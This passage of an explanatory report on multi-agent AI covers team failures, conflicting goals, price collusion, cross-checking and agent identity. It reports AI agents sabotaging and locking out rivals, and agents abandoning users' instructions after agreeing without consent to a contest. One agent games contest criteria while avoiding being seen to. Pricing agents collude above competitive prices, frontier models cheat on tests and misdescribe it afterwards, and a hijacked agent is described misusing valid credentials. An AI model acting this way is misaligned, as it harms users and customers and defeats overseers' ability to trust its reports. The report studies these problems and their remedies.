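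In the hardest code-merging scenario, adding a lead reduced Opus 5 teams from 65% of the best possible value to 38%, and Sonnet 5 teams from 55% to 44%. Teams averaged 97% across the scenarios once the lead and the other agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead immediately dropped the last item. Paliskara and colleagues also reran failed group bookings and let only a lead place the order. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 47% of these reruns, almost the same as the 46% in reruns without any change.

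Having the booking software refuse an order until the agent placing it had read all its messages worked much better. This raised the success rate of the reruns to 73% for Opus 5 and from 30% to 62% for Sonnet 5. In the clinic, the best remedy was instructing agents not to refer urgent patients elsewhere, to act on news from relatives, and to book before ending the call. These instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams from 65% to 92%, above the single agents, which didn't receive them.

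These repairs gave the agents priorities, a procedure or a check, but mostly didn't change the models' concern for other users. They also required someone with authority over the whole system. A company can install a block in its own booking software, but nobody can appoint a lead for agents that happen to meet on the open internet.

### When users want opposite things

In a third experiment from its study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic gave agents goals they couldn't all achieve. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for up to four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

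All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disguised their own and revoked each other's access. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

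In many of these truces, the agents recognized that their orders conflicted, apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. Counting only final outcomes does not show these lockouts, which could do lasting damage in a real company. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate is independent of other capabilities, and that more capable models can also use force faster.

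A truce may also fail the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed, without their users' consent, to a contest between the versions of the program, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. The agent programming in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

The three agents in each episode also ran on the same model, which probably made it easier for them to understand each other. A Mythos 5 agent facing an older model, or one from another company, might be unable to reach a truce.

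### When cooperation harms customers

Cooperation between agents can hurt people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told them to maximize their own profit. In the textbook version of this game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If two sellers charge €15 for something that costs them €10, either can win all the customers by charging €14.99. The other then undercuts that price, and this continues until the price is close to €10.

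Agents with a private channel started colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard. Matching harms customers if the shared price stays above the competitive level, but Anthropic doesn't report the price.

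In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents consistently set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Prices were much higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it mentioned that lower prices can increase sales, even though the agents knew this in both cases. Newer models behaved in much the same way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that some agents kept prices high even when they sold identical goods and the cheapest seller took the whole market. Older pricing algorithms usually compete prices down in that setting.

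Such collusion can be easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that it weakened when the agents differed, and that a simple instruction to avoid it brought prices close to cost. But sellers have little reason to give that instruction.

The problem extends beyond prices. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A traveler comparing fares through several booking agents benefits when those agents pass on accurate information but loses when they agree on a common price.

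### Does cooperation come with capability or with training?

The truces are the best evidence that newer models are more willing to cooperate. But the models in that experiment all came from Anthropic, which may have changed its training for such situations as well as making the models more capable. Comparing models from several developers helps separate these two explanations.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, two players who always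 cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10 each.

In games where players only had to coordinate, the models' scores were similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation rates varied more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

The gap between those two extremes is unreliable because the models faced different opponents. Affonso had nine frontier models play only against scripted strategies, while the other 16 models also played against each other. Opponents strongly affect how often a model cooperates. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% after a defection.

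Comparisons among the 16 models are safer, and they show opposite trends in two model families. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Both families became more capable, so capability alone can't explain the changes. Affonso suggests that differences in post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from text, are responsible, but he observed finished models and couldn't test this directly.

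Agents with similar cooperation rates can also have different motives. In the tenth and last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. An agent that cooperates only while its partner can punish it is a risk in their last transaction, or in one worth more than all their future business.

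More capable models do seem to understand games better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. Newer models that reason before they answer cooperated almost always, while older ones sometimes failed to recognize that cooperating was best. But the newer models varied in how they ended a repeated prisoner's dilemma, from continuing to cooperate to systematically defecting in the last round.

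These results suggest that willingness depends mainly on training and instructions, while capability determines how well a model can act on it. Agents equally inclined to avoid a price war form a more stable cartel if they are better at interpreting each other's prices. Capability may still affect willingness directly, since an agent has to recognize a conflict before it can propose a truce. Measuring that effect would require varying the training while keeping capability fixed, which none of these studies did.

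A booking agent's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the travel agent when their interests differ, and its behavior may change when its owner switches models. The travel agent can depend more on the booking agent's incentives than on its disposition. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Contracts that tied payments to the outcome, and mediators that players could delegate their decisions to, did most to restore cooperation. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing, as they do for an agent that buys from many sellers.

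## How well do agents catch errors in each other's work?

If the travel agent can check the refund terms itself, it matters much less whether the booking agent misread them or chose to hide them. But checks vary widely in how much they can establish. The travel agent learns very little from the easiest check, which is asking the booking agent whether it is sure.

### The sender's own report

An agent that doesn't know an answer may hallucinate, confidently presenting an invented statement as fact. *The Six Sigma Agent* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who reported hallucination rates of 28% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on long-form writing tasks.

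Suppose two agents each know the answers to 60% of the questions. The first guesses wrongly on half of the rest and declines the others, so 25% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only 5% of the rest and declines the others, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. Another agent that sees only a confident answer can't tell which kind of agent gave it.

Agents also break the rules of a task to get a result that looks like success. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating without prompting them to cheat, and all five took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A monitoring model read the full record of each run, and the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

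Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. When the testers did this, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time. The "completed" status in an A2A task is also a self-report by the agent.

### From proofs to votes

A machine-checked proof is the strongest check available. The sender writes its claim and argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless that program has a bug, it rejects every faulty argument, however persuasive the sender is. However, the proof can't show that the formal claim matches what the user wanted. It might show that a payment program never charges more than €300, but not that €300 is the limit the user had in mind. Running the check takes little effort, but putting the claim into formal terms can take a lot of work, and it is hopeless for a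 statement such as "this hotel is quiet".

A test runs an agent's work and compares the result with the expected one. If the test is sound, a failure proves that something is wrong. A pass shows only that the work handles the cases someone thought to include, which is why ChatDev's reviewer could approve a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. Tests take little effort to run but much more to write well, and an agent that can see or edit them may pass them without doing the job.

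In recomputation, the checker returns to the sources and works out the answer itself. The travel agent would open the airline's fare rules and read the refund clause. This catches misreadings, invented facts and old prices, but not errors in the source, and the checker may misread the same footnote as the sender. Recomputation can take as much work as the original task. It also requires access to the sources, which the checker often lacks, as in the Salesforce study, where no agent went back to a source to test another's claim.

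A second model can instead read the result and judge whether it looks right. This takes one model call and works on almost anything, including prose. It catches contradictions, skipped requirements and factual mistakes that the checker has the information to spot. The checker will probably miss a fluent misstatement of a fare rule it has no information about.

Finally, several models can judge the result and let the majority decide. This takes several calls and removes occasional slips, but it lets through any mistake that most of the voters share. Voting adds no evidence about the ticket, so one agent that has read the fare rules is more useful than nine that haven't read them.

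### When a critic does harm

A checker's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a checker that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

When an agent makes fewer errors, a checker's objections to its work are more likely to be mistaken, even if the checker is just as accurate as before. Suppose a booking agent sends 100 quotes, 10 of them wrong, to a checker that rejects 80% of wrong quotes and 10% of right ones. The checker rejects 8 wrong quotes and 9 right ones, so just over half of its objections are mistaken. If the booking agent improves and only 2 quotes are wrong, the same checker rejects about 2 wrong quotes and 10 right ones.

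A false alarm wastes time if someone looks again and keeps the original answer. It does real damage if the critic replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If a share w of the answers are wrong, and the critic repairs a share r of those and spoils a share h of the right ones, accuracy changes by

wr − (1 − w)h.

A critic that corrects 30% of wrong answers but also makes 5% of right answers wrong would raise accuracy by 9 percentage points if 40% of the answers were wrong to begin with (12 − 3). If only 10% were wrong, it would lower accuracy by 1.5 points (3 − 4.5).

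Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often agents repaired or harmed each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. In each chain of three agents, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed both and gave the final answer. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations. The repair and harm rates are shares of all questions, and they match the counts for one of the three benchmarks, the 263 exam questions of AGIEval, although Barrak describes them as aggregates. On these questions, the planners got 377 of 2,104 answers wrong across the eight combinations. The executors reduced this to 287 and the critics to 228.

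We can use these counts to calculate how each critic treated wrong answers, how it treated right ones, and how accurate the answers it received would have to be before it did more harm than good.

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Critic does net harm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 of 85 (25%) | 2 of 704 (0.3%) | 98.9% accuracy |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 134 (31%) | 7 of 655 (1.1%) | 96.6% accuracy |
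| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 of 68 (24%) | 10 of 458 (2.2%) | 91.5% accuracy |

All three critics helped, but each repaired less than a third of the errors. The answers that Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed were already 87% accurate, not far below the level at which its feedback would have started to do harm. The real thresholds are probably lower than the table suggests, because a better executor's remaining errors are harder to repair. Several counts are also very small.

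The gain over a single strong model was modest. A chain of three Gemini agents scored 93.5% on these questions, and one Gemini agent alone scored 92.4%. According to Barrak, such chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and take much longer.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

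If three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if they are all right or all wrong together in half of all cases, perhaps because they learned the same false fact, the vote is wrong 10% of the time in that half and 6.4% of the time overall. Adding more checkers reduces errors only in the half where they err independently.

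| Checkers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.04% |

Adding checkers never brings the last column below 5%. In this simple model, the share of cases that the checkers decide together equals the correlation ρ between any two checkers' errors. If each checker has error rate p, the vote's error rate can't fall below ρp.

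The voting rule also affects how many errors a group of checkers catches. Suppose three independent checkers each detect 80% of wrong quotes and reject 10% of right ones. If it takes two of them to reject a quote, they catch 89.6% of the wrong quotes and reject 2.8% of the right ones. If one objection is enough, they catch 99.2% but reject 27.1% of the right ones. Rejecting on a single objection makes sense for a large payment that a person can review, but much less sense for thousands of small ones.

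### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 found that they increasingly do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

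κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65.3% by chance. They would both be right on 64%, and would happen to choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

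Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points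 more agreement, compared with 2 points for sharing a company.

Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than from a flaw the models share. Strong models get few questions wrong, and the ones they miss may have one especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

The trend also doesn't mean that stronger models fail together more often overall. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

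p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two older models each err 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, while two newer models each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. The older pair fails together in 13.2% of cases and the newer pair in 5.5%. But when the first model is wrong, the second is right 56% of the time in the older pair and only 45% of the time in the newer pair. Better models can therefore make fewer errors together and still be able to catch a smaller share of each other's errors.

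### What a second opinion adds

Studies from 2026 have tested how much independent information such checks contain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He then calculated how many fully independent judges would carry the same information:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

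where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would have been right almost always. The scores were low partly because Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. People weren't independent by this measure either, but they came closer, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

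Choosing a checker from another model family may do little to stop false claims from getting past both models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged the same true and false claims. The researchers read the models' judgments from their text and with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of truth or falsehood in a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

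The formula for two models shows why the benefit is small. If each model errs 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. An agent choosing a checker should therefore give more weight to the checker's accuracy on the task than to its model family.

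*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found only a weak link between diversity and shared mistakes. It scored how differently models seem to produce their answers and, after adjusting for capability, found that higher scores went with slightly fewer identical wrong answers across ten benchmarks, with average correlations of about −0.1.

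Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. For example, two models are each asked separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors for text answers, depending on the dataset.

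The average correlation between pairs of models can also hide how often the whole group fails together. If every model is wrong on the same questions, and these make up a share β of the total, no vote can score above 1 − β, because a vote can't choose an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs had predicted 2.3%. The true rate of shared failure could be lower than 5.2%, because 17 problems are few and a wrong answer in the answer key would make every model appear to fail.

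The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' shared flaws. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance and it happens, they have made identical errors, although neither reasoned badly. The human range also comes from other research on different questions.

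### Identical choices and a taste for one's own work

Agents running on the same base model can make very similar choices even when they have thousands of options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a game-building task, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, where each agent had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

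Agents' tendency to make the same choices can lead them all to the same bad decision, though some shared choices, such as a branch name, aren't mistakes. In a job queue with limited capacity, Anthropic's agents each set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents' behavior to vary more in the real world, where they have different histories and models.

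Language models used as judges also favor their own output, according to 2024 studies cited by Goel and colleagues. Because of this bias, an agent reviewing its own model's work can reject a good human correction and restore the original mistake.

Switching to another model as the judge removes only part of the bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from other models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, and the effect remained after they adjusted for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Kim, Garg and colleagues showed how this happens on HELM by using one model's answers as the key for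 marking the others. When the judge and the other model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. The judge also marks a better model's correct answers as wrong when its own answers are wrong.

These biases also affect research on teams of agents. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared ways of combining answers from different models on 42 tasks. Answers picked by judges won 81% of comparisons with a single model's answer, while answers blended from several models won 18%. But the judges who scored the results had also helped pick the answers being scored. When independent judges scored them, the direction of the results held, but the effects shrank by 53% to 67%.

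### A million steps without an error

Voting has still succeeded on one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

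A separate agent made each move. It saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system kept sampling replies until one answer was three votes ahead of all others. If a reply is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

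1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If agents make one error in a thousand replies and the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3), voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle, which takes about a million moves, is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the same agents would make about a thousand errors. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

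MAKER also threw away overlong or badly formatted replies before the vote. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted ones often came from confused reasoning. When the researchers repaired such replies instead of discarding them, far more moves had two wrong votes in a row. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Several conditions made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out what to do. Each step was tiny and had one right answer, and the system could count votes by exact match. The right answer was also far more likely than any wrong one, which the researchers could measure in advance because they knew the solution. Above all, errors rarely fell on the same step. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times.

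Copies of one small model thus made nearly independent errors, while Kohli's nine judges from seven families did not, probably because the errors were of different kinds. An agent that has the full position and an explicit method makes occasional slips, which repeated votes remove because another attempt will usually avoid them. An agent that misunderstands a fare rule will probably misunderstand it again, and so may other models that learned from similar text, so repeated votes leave the error in place.

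For this puzzle, a few lines of ordinary code would be a better check than a vote, because they can tell whether a move is legal and follows the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps, not because it needs language models. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also had to split up the task themselves, but they leave open whether important real tasks can be divided into steps this small.

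### The independence assumption in "The Six Sigma Agent"

*The Six Sigma Agent* claims similar reliability for office work such as checking invoices. The system sends each small task to five agents and adds more, up to 13, if they disagree. The researchers, from the company Lyzr, state that this lets cheap models with a 5% error rate reach 3.4 errors per million, the Six Sigma standard that the system is named after.

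The appendix calculates that figure rather than counting observed errors. It uses the binomial formula for independent votes, which also gives the 2.8% for three checkers. The calculation is also wrong, since 13 independent agents with a 5% error rate would produce a wrong majority about once per million tasks.

The researchers justify independence by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings, but their own measurements contradict it. They report a correlation between errors of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 with more random sampling and to 0.08 with different model families. They also give a formula for the error rate of a vote with correlated errors:

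(1 − ρ) × P + ρp,

where P is the error rate of the vote with independent errors. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is still a worthwhile improvement on 5%, but it is more than a thousand times the advertised rate. With the correlation that Kohli measured, the vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Because of an algebraic mistake, the paper nevertheless concludes that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. Solving its formula for the correlation ρ, with 13 agents and a target of 3.4 errors per million, gives a limit of about 0.00005. With the 11 agents in the paper's worked example, no correlation is tolerable, because the error rate would exceed the target even if the agents' errors were independent.

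The rule for adding agents causes another problem. As written, it stops the system as soon as 60% of the votes agree, so the system accepts a wrong answer if three of five agents give it. On a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers match, this happens in about 1,160 of every million tasks even if the errors are independent.

The researchers acknowledge that voting fails when all the agents share a bias, and they recommend mixing model families. To show by observation an error rate of 3.4 per million, they would need to check nearly 900,000 completed tasks against known answers and find no errors.

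## How can an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

The payment agent has to find out which agent is asking for the money and whose permission that agent has, because even a perfect check of the fare can't show whether the cardholder agreed to pay it. Cryptography can help establish both the agent's identity and its permission. Unlike a second opinion, a signature is no less reliable when the two agents run on the same model.

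Agents are harder to identify than people or servers. A person has one body and can use the same passport for years, and a server usually runs the software its owner installed, at an address that seldom changes. But anyone with access to an agent's files can start many copies of it with the same prompt and memory. Its operator may replace the base model without changing the agent's name, so an agent that handled refunds well in May may handle them differently in June. An agent also usually acts for somebody else, so the recipient of a request may know which agent sent it but not whom that agent acts for.

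### Operator, software, instance and user

A request from the booking agent involves four identities.

| Identity | In the travel case | Why a receiver might need it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The booking company | To know who is liable | Rarely |
| Software | The agent's code, prompt and base model | To know what behavior to expect | With every update |
| Running instance | The copy that started at 14:02 for this request | To stop or investigate that copy | With every start |
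| User | The traveler | To know whose permission applies | With every customer |

An ordinary website certificate covers only the operator, because it binds a key to a domain name. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. A thief who took over the booking company's servers could still misuse the company's name but couldn't pass off altered code as the developer's. The proposal is a design without measurements. A signature on a code package also doesn't prove that the agent is running that package. Proving that requires evidence from the machine itself.

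Existing systems often don't distinguish between an agent's software and a particular running instance of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this problem in November at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If an agent creates a subagent for part of a job, it isn't obvious whether a service should treat the subagent as the same client or a new one. NIST has also asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries.

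A2A identifies an agent by the web address of its card, so the agent's name may change when the company moves to another cloud provider. Old logs then refer to an agent that no longer seems to exist. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes names that consist of the responsible organization, a description of the agent's job and a unique number, with the current address stored separately. An agent keeps its name when it moves but needs a new one when its job changes. Replacing the base model doesn't require a new name, however, so an agent may behave differently under the same name.

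### How two agents authenticate each other

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a running program, which engineers call a workload, and reuses the methods programs already use to identify themselves. The most common is mutual TLS, a version of the encryption behind secure websites in which both sides prove who they are. In simplified form, the booking agent identifies itself to the travel agent as follows.

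1. Key: When the booking agent starts, the software around its model generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. Certificate: An issuer examines where and how the program is running. It then signs a statement that binds the public key to a name, such as spiffe://booking.example/fares, and to an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
3. Challenge: The travel agent opens a connection and sends a random number that it has never used before.
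4. Signed reply: The booking agent sends its certificate. It also computes a hash of the exchange so far, including the random number, and signs it with its private key.
5. Check: The travel agent verifies the issuer's signature, the name and the expiry time. It then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signed reply.

The travel agent identifies itself in the same way. An impostor that copies the certificate still lacks the private key, and replaying an earlier reply fails because it contains the wrong random number. Forwarding the challenge to the real booking agent and passing back the answer also fails, because the signed exchange includes the temporary keys for the impostor's connection to the booking agent, and its connection to the travel agent has different ones.

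The proof works only if the travel agent already accepts its issuer. That is easy to arrange inside one company. Two companies usually have no prior agreement for the interaction, according to IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026). Public certificate authorities act as shared issuers for websites, but a basic website certificate confirms only that the applicant controls a domain. A fraudster who registers a plausible domain can therefore pass every step.

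Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to the keys, since a malicious web page could otherwise cause the model to disclose them. The surrounding software does the signing.

Mutual TLS protects a connection only as far as the next machine. Large companies often end the connection at a gateway and open a new one behind it, so the booking agent sees the gateway's identity instead of the travel agent's. To fix this, the sender can also sign each message. In one format, the sender attaches a short-lived token that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, and signs the token with the private key that matches its certificate. The recipient can reject a token that is meant for someone else or that it has already seen.

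Many operators do none of this and rely on long-lived access keys, known as static API keys. According to NIST, these are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. IAMDevBox, a website on identity management, reports that in a study of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, the web's usual system for granting limited access. That study covered published code, which operators may run with different settings, and some of the keys may give access to the service behind the server without identifying the caller. Both counts predate MCP's July 2026 revision, so practice may have improved since.

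### Following a permission through the travel case

Authentication shows that the request for €240 came from the booking agent. To show that the traveler agreed, the agents need to send her permission with the request. Suppose she allows one flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday for at most €300, and her permission expires at midnight. In the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, her permission is the first block of a token, and each agent that delegates the task adds its own signed block.

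| Signed by | Given to | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's device | Travel agent | Search, hold and pay for one flight, up to €300 | Midnight |
| Travel agent | Booking agent | Hold and pay for the quoted flight, up to €240 | 14:30 |
| Booking agent | Payment agent | Charge €240 for that flight | 14:10 |

The payment agent verifies all three signatures, starting with a key it can link to the cardholder. It confirms that each signer is the agent named in the previous block and that the number of handoffs is within the limit set in the first block. Finally, it checks the requested charge against the restrictions in every block.

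If P₀ is the set of actions the traveler allows and Rᵢ is the set that the restrictions in the i-th added block allow, then after n handoffs the remaining permission is

Pₙ = P₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

An action has to be in all of these sets, so a new block can remove actions but never add any. The booking agent also can't delete the travel agent's block to recover the €300 limit, because that would require a secret key that the travel agent didn't pass on.

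The table shows how the payment agent's checks deal with different kinds of misuse.

| Event | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The booking agent requests €340 | The amount exceeds the limit in the chain |
| The booking agent changes the traveler's €300 to €500 | The signature on the first block |
| A thief presents a copy of the token at 15:00 | The expiry time |
| A thief presents the copy at 14:05 | Proof of the booking agent's private key, if the payment agent demands it |
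| The booking agent submits the same charge twice | The payment agent's own record of used tokens, if it keeps one |
| A malicious web page hijacks the booking agent, which then buys a useless ticket for €240 within the rules | None |

A budget in AIP is a ceiling, not a running balance, so the token doesn't stop an agent from spending €240 twice. The payment agent has to keep count to enforce "one flight". Prakash also acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent someone from replaying it before it expires. The simplest AIP rules cover only tools, budget, number of handoffs and expiry, so restricting an agent to one particular flight needs a more elaborate rule.

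An agent's identity doesn't reveal its intent. A hijacked agent still has the right key and a genuine permission, and so would an agent whose operator was dishonest from the start. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the logs.

A narrower permission limits the damage. If the travel agent's block names the flight, the airline and the refund terms, the hijacked agent has little room for fraud. But the travel agent must then know exactly what it wants before it delegates, and it gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent useful. Identification also helps afterward. Flanagan notes that if an agent exceeds a traveler's budget, a record of who was involved and what authority each had would help settle who pays.

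Another remedy is to ask the traveler before every payment, but NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit in login systems by sending prompts until the victim approves one. Some developers therefore let users approve a plan in advance. Further requests for approval seem best reserved for payments that are large or outside the plan.

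### Four designs

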